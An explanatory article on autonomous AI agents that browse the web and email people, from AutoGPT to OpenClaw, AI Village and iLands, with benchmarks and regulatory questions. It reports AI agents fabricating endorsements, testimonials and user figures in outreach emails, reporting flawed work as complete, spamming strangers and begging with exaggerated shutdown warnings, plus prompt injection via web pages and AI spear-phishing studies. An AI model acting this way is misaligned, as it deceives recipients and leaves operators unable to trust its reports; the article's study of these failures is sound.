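# Autonomous AI agents that browse the web and contact people, and how they should be regulated

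## What are these agents, and how does a language model come to send an email?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and carrying out one step after another toward a goal. A person states the goal once, for instance "find five suppliers and ask each for a price". The agent can then search the web, open pages, save files and, if someone has given it access to the necessary accounts, send email, post on social media or fill in forms without further instructions. AutoGPT, a free program released in March 2023, made the idea famous, and OpenClaw, a similar program, did so again in early 2026. Because agents can write to people who never agreed to deal with them, their use raises questions about who is responsible for what they send, whether they must identify themselves, and which steps a person should confirm first.

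Researchers do not agree on which systems count as agents. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if it pursues more complex goals, copes with messier surroundings, makes and changes its own plan, and acts directly instead of only advising. For example, a system that finds a landlord's address and sends a tenant's complaint acts more directly than a chatbot that only helps the tenant word it.

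### From text to action

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. By itself it cannot send anything, because it has no mailbox or internet connection. It also retains nothing between calls. An agent framework, which is ordinary software around the model, supplies the mailbox, the connection and the memory.

The framework puts a list of commands into the prompt, with an instruction to answer in a fixed format. When the model writes one of those commands, which is known as a tool call, the framework carries it out and copies the result into the next prompt. This repeats until the model writes the command for "finished" or someone stops the process. To give the model memory, the framework saves text to a file or database and pastes some of it into later prompts. The model can't use saved text that the framework leaves out.

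*Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, shows how little software a language model needs to take actions. In it, a developer reconstructed AutoGPT's prompt, which listed twenty commands, including "google", "browse_website", "write_to_file", "send_tweet" and "task_complete". The model had to reply in JSON, a format that programs can read, with its reasoning, a plan, some self-criticism and a single command. The developer spent a night doing the framework's job by hand, giving the prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4 and pasting the results back in. Given the goal "write a short story about flowers", the model first issued a command to search Google for types of flowers and their meanings. The last step in its plan was to tweet the finished story to the user, which the listed commands allowed but the goal hadn't mentioned.

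That list had no command for email, but adding one takes only another line in the prompt and a little code to run it. Suppose an operator gives an agent a mailbox and the goal of finding out whether the community garden on Mill Lane has a free plot.

| Step | What the model writes | What the framework does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A search command with the query "Mill Lane community garden contact" | Sends the query to Bing or Google and pastes the titles and links into the next prompt |
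| 2 | A command to open the second link | Fetches the page and pastes in its text |
| 3 | A command to save the secretary's address, which appears on the page | Adds the address to a memory file |
| 4 | A draft of a polite enquiry | Keeps the draft in the prompt |
| 5 | A send command with the address, a subject line and the draft | Logs in to the mailbox and sends the message |
| 6 | A note that the enquiry went out, with the time | Adds the note to the memory file |
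| 7 | A command to check for a reply tomorrow, or to look for another garden | Runs that command, and the loop continues |

In both step 1 and step 5, the model writes a command name and a few words to go with it. The only difference is the effect outside the loop, where a search query bothers nobody but the email reaches a garden secretary who has never heard of the agent. The software treats the two commands alike unless someone has built in a check before the send command runs.

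Because of step 2, the text of a stranger's web page becomes part of the prompt. The model also gets its instructions from the prompt, so that text can steer the agent, as the operator's goal does. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns users of the agent in its Chrome browser that a page, email or document may contain instructions that they cannot see but the agent can. Its examples include an agent that posts the user's private information on a public site or forwards their Gmail messages to an outside service.

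### From WebGPT to ChaosGPT

OpenAI had a loop of this kind running in 2021, but it took no outbound actions, meaning steps that affect anyone beyond the operator's own systems. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. At each turn the model received a written summary of its current state, including the question and the text of the current page, and replied with one command: search Bing, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage, or stop. Each turn started with a fresh prompt, so the summary was the model's only memory. GPT-3 could not use the command format without further training, so the team collected about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. Human judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

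Nakano and colleagues let the model search Bing and follow existing links, but not fill in forms. With forms, they wrote, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and training would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. OpenAI conceded in its own account of the project that even this limited access "can have side-effects". Nakano and colleagues proposed that the burden of proving it safe to give models web access should grow as the models become more capable.

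Within eighteen months, AutoGPT took the opposite approach. Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of the company Significant Gravitas, uploaded it to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, according to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023). GPT-4, then a few weeks old, could follow a command format from a description in the prompt, so the thousands of demonstrations were no longer necessary, and anyone with a paid OpenAI account could run AutoGPT at home.

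BabyAGI appeared at almost the same time. Its maker, Yohei Nakajima, was a venture capitalist in Seattle who wanted to see whether GPT-4 could run a company by itself. Belcic and Stryker explain in *What is BabyAGI?* that it works in a loop: it creates tasks, carries them out and puts the remaining ones in order. It stores the results in a vector database, which retrieves passages by similarity of meaning. Nakajima's original version did not execute its responses, according to Kahn, but anyone can remove the limits an author builds into an open-source framework. Other developers copied the code and within weeks had versions that acted on the internet, and one user showed BabyAGI running a sales-prospecting operation.

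The most famous early use was a stunt in which a user gave AutoGPT the name ChaosGPT, told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality, and let it run without approving its actions. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the model searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found an article on the Soviet Tsar Bomba, and planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers. It also started a second agent to help with the research. When that agent's replies called for peace, the model made a plan to deceive it, which failed, and then went back to searching Google. The run produced two tweets, posted on an account with 19 followers.

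### What AutoGPT managed and where it failed

Short research jobs sometimes worked. *Tooling up with Auto-GPT*, in Cosmos, describes Auto-GPT reading a website, summarising the research covered there, and stopping by itself when it had finished. When a reporter for New Atlas asked for singalong songs, the agent chose five easy ones and began assembling sheets of lyrics and chords. The reporter found its opening plans "often extremely impressive", but it tended to get stuck on an external website, searching repeatedly without progress.

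Will Knight of Wired asked AutoGPT to find a public figure's email address, a task close to steps 1 to 3 of the garden example. It could not do so accurately. A wrong address is a nuisance to the person who asked if the agent only reports back, but an agent that also sends the email will contact the wrong stranger.

These single trials by journalists can't establish a success rate, but they are consistent with what people who studied the program said about it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* observed that such agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes. Limited memory was part of the cause. AutoGPT's prompt included a warning that the model's short-term memory was limited to 4,000 words and an instruction to save anything important to files immediately. If the record of a failed attempt dropped out of the prompt, nothing in the prompt would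 keep the model from repeating it. The forum developer also found bugs, such as a helper agent that never received the search results it needed.

Toner and colleagues make the more general point that an agent with some chance of failing at each step fails far more often on long tasks than on short ones. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes a twenty-step task only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 82%. Small improvements in the model therefore let the agent complete many more long tasks, which is a good part of why current agents get so much further than AutoGPT did.

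Failure also cost money. GPT-4 cost at least three cents per thousand tokens of prompt (a token is about three-quarters of a word), so a hundred rounds with 4,000-token prompts came to $12, not counting the model's output. The New Atlantis' *Why I Fired My AI Agent* describes the program as running until it finished the task or ran out of money. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk. That was a fair judgement in April 2023. A year later, Toner and colleagues thought the early agents had been of little practical use but had shown that a model that can write may be much closer to one that can act than people had supposed.

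### What OpenClaw changed

OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot and then briefly Moltbot, runs the same loop. By mid-February 2026 it had more than 200,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), published by the AI company Hugging Face and written by a researcher there who put OpenClaw on a small computer in the office, describes it as a set of prompts, a connector to the owner's services, and a timer.

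An agent contacts people through a connector, such as a command or a linked account. Users launched AutoGPT from a command line, and in the reconstructed prompt the tweet command was its only direct way of addressing the public. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Northeastern University, describes OpenClaw as a gateway between messaging channels and an AI coding agent. The operator talks to it through WhatsApp, Discord, Telegram or iMessage, and can connect Slack, email and a calendar. A chat connection is mainly meant to let the agent and its operator reach each other. But an account that can message its owner can usually message other people too, so the agent has a way to contact them from the first day.

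The timer, or "heartbeat", lets the agent run without a person starting it each time. Every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login), OpenClaw gives the model a turn in its main conversation, and the operator can supply a checklist of things to look at. Another framework, Hermes, has a similar feature. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes how the software inserts a message in the role of the user when the session is idle and the interval has passed. The model is still answering a prompt, but a timer triggers it. By default, OpenClaw doesn't send the heartbeat's messages anywhere until the operator picks a destination. The Hugging Face researcher had the agent send a briefing every morning and a nudge about work twice a week.

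The agent's prompts are stored in seven editable text files, which cover such things as its identity, long-term memory, tools and user. The agent updates these files itself. When the researcher noticed it going in circles over a faulty script and told it to take notes on what it had already tried, it wrote itself a lasting reminder to do so and mostly followed it, which partly fixed AutoGPT's worst problem. The agent is also less restricted in its choice of tools. AutoGPT's prompt restricted the model to the listed commands. When the researcher's agent was asked to find a cheaper way of transcribing voice messages, it built a transcription program, tested it and set itself up to use it.

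One of the seven files, SOUL.md, holds the agent's personality. The stock version, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It also encourages the model to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking. Another line, "Check before public or outbound actions nobody asked for," matters a good deal to outsiders.

That line may offer little protection, because it is a sentence in a prompt, which a model may or may not follow. The operator can rewrite the file in a minute, and the agent can rewrite it too. The file is also an odd place for a safety rule, since OpenClaw advises users to keep SOUL.md for voice and style and to put operating rules in another file. An operator who replaces the stock personality with a more combative one may delete the rule without noticing. One OpenClaw agent later attacked a programmer publicly.

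### Who controls what

Several parties have a hand in the email to the garden secretary, and they control different things.

The developer trains the language model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and Anthropic does with Claude. Training shapes what the model will do and what it will refuse. The developer can also cut off customers who reach the model over the internet. According to Hugging Face, Anthropic bans people who run OpenClaw on an ordinary subscription, and they have to pay by the token instead. OpenClaw can also use a model that runs on the operator's own computer, and the developer can't cut off access to that.

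Framework authors, such as Richards and Nakajima, write the loop, the list of tools, the stock prompts and the default settings. Defaults matter because many people never change them, but authors cannot enforce them once the code is public. In its documentation for *Auto-GPT*, Significant Gravitas disclaimed all liability, made users solely responsible for actions based on the program's output, and had them agree to cover the developers' legal costs. Those terms are addressed to users, and the garden secretary is not a user.

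The operator sets the agent up and therefore has the most direct control over its goal, model, accounts, budget, approval settings and off switch. When the agent runs on a timer, the operator exercises much of that control in advance or not at all. The Hugging Face researcher was still assigning tasks at midnight when the agent replied that it was time to go to sleep and that everything would be ready by morning.

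A platform is any service through which the agent acts, such as an email provider, a social network or GitHub. It can limit or close an account regardless of the operator's settings. For example, Google's free search allowance limited AutoGPT users to 100 official queries a day. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for instance, trains Gemini, builds the agent in Chrome and runs Gmail.

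The third party, here the secretary, doesn't run the agent, didn't agree to deal with it, and controls none of the above. She sees an email, and unless it includes this information, she may not be able to tell whether a model wrote it, who set the goal, or whether anyone read it before it was sent.

### Capability and autonomy

Whether a person reads an email before the agent sends it depends on the agent's autonomy, which people often confuse with its capability. Capability is how hard a task the agent can complete, while autonomy is how much it can do before a person has to confirm anything.

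AutoGPT shows that autonomy and capability are separate. By default, it waited for its operator's approval before each action. The operator typed "y" to authorise one command, "y -5" to authorise the next five, or "n" to quit. Adding "--continuous" at launch removed these stops. The program became no more capable, because the model, tools and goal stayed the same. Significant Gravitas advised against the setting because the agent might run forever or do things its user would not usually authorise. ChaosGPT ran this way, with complete autonomy but very little capability. It is just as easy to build a very capable agent with little autonomy, such as one that drafts excellent emails but sends none until its operator has approved the text.

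Switching models may also change how often an agent consults anyone, even if the operator leaves the approval settings alone. The Hugging Face researcher tried different models inside the same OpenClaw installation. Claude took the initiative and solved problems unaided, while OpenAI's Codex kept stopping to ask about trivial things, such as whether it could download the model it had just been told to run. This is one user's impression, and the researcher suspected that OpenClaw's prompts suited Claude.

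## What can such agents do today?

The best agents of late 2026 complete short tasks in a web browser correctly almost every time. Published results show that they complete fewer than half of longer tasks without a mistake, where a longer task is one that involves several programs and would take a skilled person an hour or two. There is much less evidence about what happens when an agent needs something from a stranger, such as a reply or a donation. The longest public record suggests that a better model alone does not get a better response.

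### Finding information

AutoGPT could not reliably find one public figure's email address. BrowseComp, which Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, is now a common test of long searches. Its question writers started from obscure facts and worked backwards to 1,266 questions that a few quick searches would not answer. Each answer is short and easy to check against a stored one. People who had two hours for each question solved about 29% of them. GPT-4o with a browsing tool solved 1.9%, and OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent built for long searches, solved 51.5%. Anthropic reported 84% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a newer model, which the company describes as the state of the art in browsing.

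Every BrowseComp question has one right answer. Operators often make requests like "Find five suppliers", which has many acceptable answers and no answer key, so a high BrowseComp score doesn't guarantee that an agent will pick the right people to write to.

### Operating websites

Clicking and typing are nearly solved problems for AI agents, according to Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). The company, which tests AI models, gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and could act only through clicks and keystrokes. A program checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. An attempt cost about 17 cents with Terra and $2.90 with Opus.

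Most of the remaining errors came from misreading values on the screen. They matter because agents rarely report them. Across all the models, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of those the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. An operator who reads only the agent's final message can't tell a form with a wrong date from a correct one, and the person who receives the form may be the first to notice.

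Longer tasks are still difficult for agents. The original OSWorld has 369 desktop tasks that take people about two minutes each, and by August the best system in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had passed 90.2% of a revised version. Its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a tutorial, use an outdated reimbursement portal, find the right amount among messy receipts and trace the order through email and a bank account. Partway through, a new email changes the task, and the agent also has to ask the user about an inconsistency.

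Tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes. The strict score counts only the tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, according to the research group Epoch AI. The June figures below are XLANG Lab's own, and the others are company results collected by Steel.dev.

| System | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
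| Claude Opus 4.8 (June 2026) | 54.8% | 20.6% | Up to 500 steps per task |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | $15.70 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | Offline subset of the tasks, about 40 minutes each |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading |

The conditions differ too much for an exact ranking, though strict completion has probably risen a good deal since June. The gap between the two scores matters more to the people agents contact. Fable 5.1 passed 78% of the checkpoints but completed 42% of the tasks. An agent can get most steps right and still fail at the task, for example by emailing the right person but attaching somebody else's invoice.

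In the June runs, agents dropped constraints that the user had stated, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they could have asked, and skipped checking their work. They seldom failed at clicking or coding. They used under 7% of their budget to find and fix their own errors. These habits also affect the people an agent writes to, since an agent that overlooks new messages can overlook a request to stop writing.

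XLANG Lab ran its own copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, partly because real sites change their layout and block bots. The scores therefore measure what a model can do without many of the obstacles it would face on real sites.

Tests of professional work give similar results. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam, which has more than a thousand tasks from experts in 55 subfields and graders that compare an agent's output with hidden reference answers. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra first on this benchmark at 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. Epoch AI also tried those two models and four others on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

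### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures ability as a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise, had models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is then

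1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase every year. The doubling time was about seven months in METR's original data, which covered 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

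Those hours measure how long the work takes a human, and an agent may need far less time. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for anything that affects other people. As an illustration, if *b* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 90% of the time on three-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

The trend is more certain than any single time horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, because as of January 2026 METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more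 and had estimated the rest.

The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can be much harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed horizons from 228 tasks and found that difficulty for models barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

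A bigger reservation about agents that write to people is that METR's tasks are mostly software. METR has begun to add tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did worse on them. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a stranger would welcome an email, or a third reminder, also takes judgement, so a 27-hour horizon in software is no reason to expect an agent to handle correspondence equally well.

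### Agents with their own email accounts

The AI Village, a public project of the website AI Digest, comes closer to real use than any of these tests. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that each agent got its own computer, internet access, a Google workspace and a group chat with the other agents. Between April and December 2025, 19 models worked on 16 goals, which ranged from raising money for charity to building a following on Substack. The models that ran in spring invented contact lists and abandoned goals to work on spreadsheets, while those that ran in winter stayed on task and kept going after setbacks.

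Four agents, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1, spent 38 days on their first goal, a fundraiser, and raised $1,984 for Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium. AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* credits Twitter campaigns and direct outreach, and reports that the agents struggled with email forms and file sharing.

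In 2026 AI Digest repeated the exercise with much stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus, this time for Doctors Without Borders. The models made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. They raised $510, as Tekofsky reported in *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026).

Tekofsky attributes most of the drop to the audience. In 2025 human spectators could join the agents' chat, where they prodded and helped the agents, and people following along gave most of the money. In 2026 only agents could use the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer very novel. The agents then spent most of their promotional effort on other AIs. They had spent the previous week on social networks for agents and stayed there. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

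One of the agents, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), reported a further constraint in the blog post *$320 Raised for MSF!*, writing that the human administrators had restricted unsolicited outreach to people. Direct outreach had brought in some of the 2025 money, so the rule probably reduced donations, although Tekofsky doesn't list it among the causes. The models, the rules and the audience all changed between the two years, so the fall from $1,984 to $510 can't be used to measure the effect of any one change.

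The record helps distinguish the models' own limits from external obstacles. According to AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap*, all the 2025 agents were poor at setting priorities and tended to write coordination documents when they should have been raising money. A year later, models that were otherwise far more competent advertised a charity to other AIs, which looks like the same weakness.

The agents also faced external obstacles. AI Digest found the internet at least somewhat hostile to them, and Reddit banned o1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attracted hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, while the more capable GPT-5.4 later got barely ten. Developers can train a model to set better priorities, but they can't make Reddit restore an account or make people care about a fundraiser because an AI runs it. As agents become more common, website operators and readers may well become less patient with them.

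### Persuading people by email

The best controlled evidence on targeted email comes from research on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to click a link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that looked a person up online, compiled a profile and used it to write a tailored email. They sent each of 101 participants one of four kinds of email and counted clicks.

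| Kind of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI alone | 54% |
| AI with a person involved | 56% |

The information that the tool gathered was accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and it built a wrong profile for 4% of participants.

With about 25 people per group, a difference of two percentage points is less than one person, so the study is too small to establish that AI and human experts are equally good. The jump from 12% to 54% is too large to be due to chance, but the human experts achieved it as well, so the targeting probably explains most of it. The AI saved labour, because nobody had to research each recipient.

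A successor study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), tested AI-written phishing emails on a more vulnerable group, 108 older volunteers, and succeeded with 11% of them. This figure is lower than the 2024 result, but it doesn't show that AI became less persuasive, because the participants and emails were different. Both studies used models well behind those of late 2026, so current ones may do better.

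High click rates on deceptive emails are also weak evidence of how well an agent can sell a product or win over a sceptical official, because clicking takes little effort. The AI Village agents openly asked for money for a good cause, and gemini-3-1-pro counted only 12 human donors when the later of the two campaigns stood at $320.

### Products that send email for their users

Agents of this kind are now ordinary consumer software. XLANG Lab names OpenClaw, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as agents that already browse the web, manage files and operate desktop programs for users. OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra can research a subject online and draft a summary in the user's email.

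Some agents only draft messages, while others also send them. OpenClaw can send messages from any account that its operator connects. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it could also send email, but OpenAI required the user to supervise that step. Perplexity, an AI search company, released its Email Assistant in September 2025. When a user copies the assistant into an email thread, it proposes meeting times to the other people and sends the calendar invitation, so they correspond with software that they did not choose.

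## Why do agents contact strangers whom nobody told them to contact?

In the best-documented cases, someone gave an agent a broad goal and a working email account. Emailing people was an obvious way to make progress, and the agent chose the recipients itself. It had little reason to stop at one email, because each additional one cost the operator almost nothing. Each recipient, however, had to open the email, work out what it was and decide whether to answer.

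AI Village, the public project whose agents raised money for charity, is the best place to observe this behavior because it publishes what its agents do and much of the reasoning they write down.

### Emails about a benefits tool and a puzzle game

In autumn 2025 AI Village told its agents to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Four agents running on Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and 3.7 Sonnet) then started emailing charities to promote it. For another goal, creating a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle, the agents cloned the New York Times game Connections and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. Neither goal mentioned email, but both gave the agents a reason to look for an audience, because the tool needed users to reduce poverty and the game needed players to become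 popular.

According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the four agents tried to send about 300 emails over two weeks. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, quotes an earlier version of the post, which said that the agents "sent" about 300.

Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Different staff members turned the tool down in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined, but also that Heifer had "validated" the tool and that this was "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already approve of a product.

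The claim grew over dozens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, but the tester was o3, an OpenAI model in the same project. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and added one or two other charities that it said were about to do the same. Opus 4.1 had understood its own refusal correctly, but eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

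AI Village looked for a stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning and found none. It found that Opus 4.1's memory file, which was included in every prompt the model received, contained both the refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof, but the model apparently never compared them. An agent that treats its own and other agents' notes as fact will repeat any error in them every time it writes to someone, and the recipients can't see the notes.

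Bad notes can't be the whole explanation, because the puzzle emails also came to include false claims, without any false report to prompt them. Most of the agents began accurately and started making things up after five or ten emails. Haiku 4.5 claimed that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using it as a warm-up, and 3.7 Sonnet invented user numbers and testimonials from teachers. The only reason 3.7 Sonnet recorded for the numbers was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". Promotional emails usually contain testimonials and figures, and agents that had neither made them up.

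The model also mattered. GPT-5 sent seven emails, with some of the same false endorsements. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful, and o3 sent none. These agents had an email account and the same goals as the Claude agents, so an open goal doesn't lead every model to write to hundreds of people. Seven emails are too few to show that a model would stay truthful over a longer campaign, and AI Village suspects that GPT-5 would have got worse.

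### A thank-you note on Christmas Day

On 25 December 2025 the agents' goal was "Do random acts of kindness". An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank well-known programmers by email. One of them was Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web. Willison, a programmer and blogger, downloaded the project's log for the day and picked out the entries about Pike.

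| Time (UTC) | State of the email, from the agent's own notes |
|---|---|
| 18:37 | Pike's address is in the "To" field. The session ended before the agent could add a subject or any text. |
| 18:39 | The subject line is in place, thanking Pike for "Decades of Unix Innovation". The session ended again. |
| 18:42 | Six paragraphs of text are in place, but the agent has not checked them on the screen or clicked "Send". The Sent folder holds 58 messages. |
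| 18:43 | The agent has clicked "Send" and seen Gmail's confirmation. The Sent folder holds 59 messages, and the agent declares "Act #3" complete. |

The agent worked in short sessions and left itself a note at the end of each one, so the log shows unusually clearly what it was tracking. It checked the address, the subject line, the confirmation and the number of messages in the Sent folder. In the entries Willison published, it never considers whether Pike would like to receive the email. It counted an act of kindness as complete once it had sent the message, which it could verify without knowing how Pike reacted.

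Before emailing Pike, the agent had written to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who also designed programming languages. It sent the three emails about 15 minutes apart, then noted three more candidates. Another agent, running on GPT-5.2, thanked The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers, and added that no reply was needed.

Pike posted the email on Bluesky and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Pike objected that companies were spending trillions and damaging the planet to build machines that then thanked people for simple software. Unlike the Heifer emails, this one was polite, listed real achievements and carried a notice that it came from an AI system, so better fact-checking would not have helped. The agent was also more capable than the autumn agents, since it had the right address and they had mostly written to addresses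 that didn't exist.

The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", and Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would send such an email, although Anthropic had no part in running the project.

### iLands and agents that pay their own running costs

iLands, a platform whose agents began flooding inboxes in September 2026, had more than 27,000 agents, compared with about a dozen in AI Village. Users create the agents, and the platform gives the agents what they need to act on the internet. The agents offer to do small jobs for money, which can pay for the computing they use.

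The company's founder, Kaixin Tang, explained the arrangement in a post that Smith (2026) copied to the social network Mastodon. Each agent has a balance of "tokens", which on iLands are a currency, not pieces of text. A thousand tokens stand for about $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000, spend about 230 a day on average, and are expected to "earn their own living". An agent whose balance reaches zero goes into "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. At the time, 173 agents were in Deep Rest, and iLands was covering much of the computing cost.

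By those figures, an average agent costs 23 cents a day to run, and its starting balance lasts between 13 and 43 days. One $20 job pays for 87 more days if the agent keeps the whole fee. An agent that sent ten emails a day would therefore break even with one sale in 870 emails. Ordinary spam can also make money from a very low response rate, but an agent can refer to the recipient's own work in each message.

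Ernie Smith, a freelance writer who runs the newsletter Tedium, got more than a dozen such emails in three days. The first came from an agent calling itself Leo Ashford. It pointed out that a poem on the newsletter's error page repeats a myth about the origin of the number 404, then offered its services as an internet historian. Others offered to do Smith's research for about $25. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) points out that the agents were competing for income with Smith, who sells the same kind of work.

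Many of the offers had little to do with the people who received them. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists an agent that offered to describe what happened on exposed surveillance cameras, one that asked for payment to explain what an AI agent is, and one with a news tip about how agents were selling things but almost nobody was buying. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes other emails that simply begged for $20 and warned of a shutdown without it, some of them from agents pretending to be children. By Tang's own account, an agent that runs out of tokens goes into a recoverable rest, so the warning was at least exaggerated.

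The platform's design is enough to explain these pleas, without assuming that the agents want to survive. The platform gave each agent a falling balance and the job of topping it up. Asking strangers for money follows from that goal about as directly as emailing games journalists follows from the goal of making a puzzle popular.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness and welfare, received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning Sebo's research. A few only asked questions, such as what Sebo thought about AI systems having bodies, but most asked for a donation or offered work for pay.

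Tang apologised to Sebo publicly and wrote that the company's own review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, though the burden on recipients was "just as real". Even if nobody told any agent to write to Sebo, iLands had set up the balances, let the agents email strangers, and apparently launched without a way for one agent to know whether others had already written to the same person.

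Smith also complained that the emails broke the US law on commercial email. After the complaints, iLands added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed could block either a single email thread or the whole platform. Limits that would apply across agents were still under review in mid-September.

### Why a limit on each agent does not protect the recipient

An obvious remedy is to restrict how often each agent may write. Suppose that iLands had allowed every agent one email to a stranger per week, which is stricter than most people are with their own correspondence. If there are *N* agents, each may send *k* emails a week, and a share *p* of those emails go to the same person, that person receives

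*N* × *k* × *p*

emails a week. The limit only fixes *k*. With 27,000 agents and *k* equal to 1, the result depends on how many agents settle on the same name.

| Share of agents that choose the same person | Emails that person receives in a week |
|---|---|
| 1 in 27,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 675 | 40 |
| 1 in 100 | 270 |

The middle row shows Sebo's week. If each of the 40 emails came from a different agent, every agent could have kept to the limit and Sebo would still have received all 40.

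This matters mainly because agents tend to choose the same recipients. If they picked at random from a million addresses, 27,000 emails would average 0.027 per person, and very few people would get two. In practice, an agent looking for someone who might care about an AI agent's situation will probably search for researchers on AI consciousness, and few of them have a public profile. The Christmas agent similarly picked famous programmers. People who are easy to find and whose work fits the agent's pitch get a large share of the messages, and a per-agent limit doesn't protect them.

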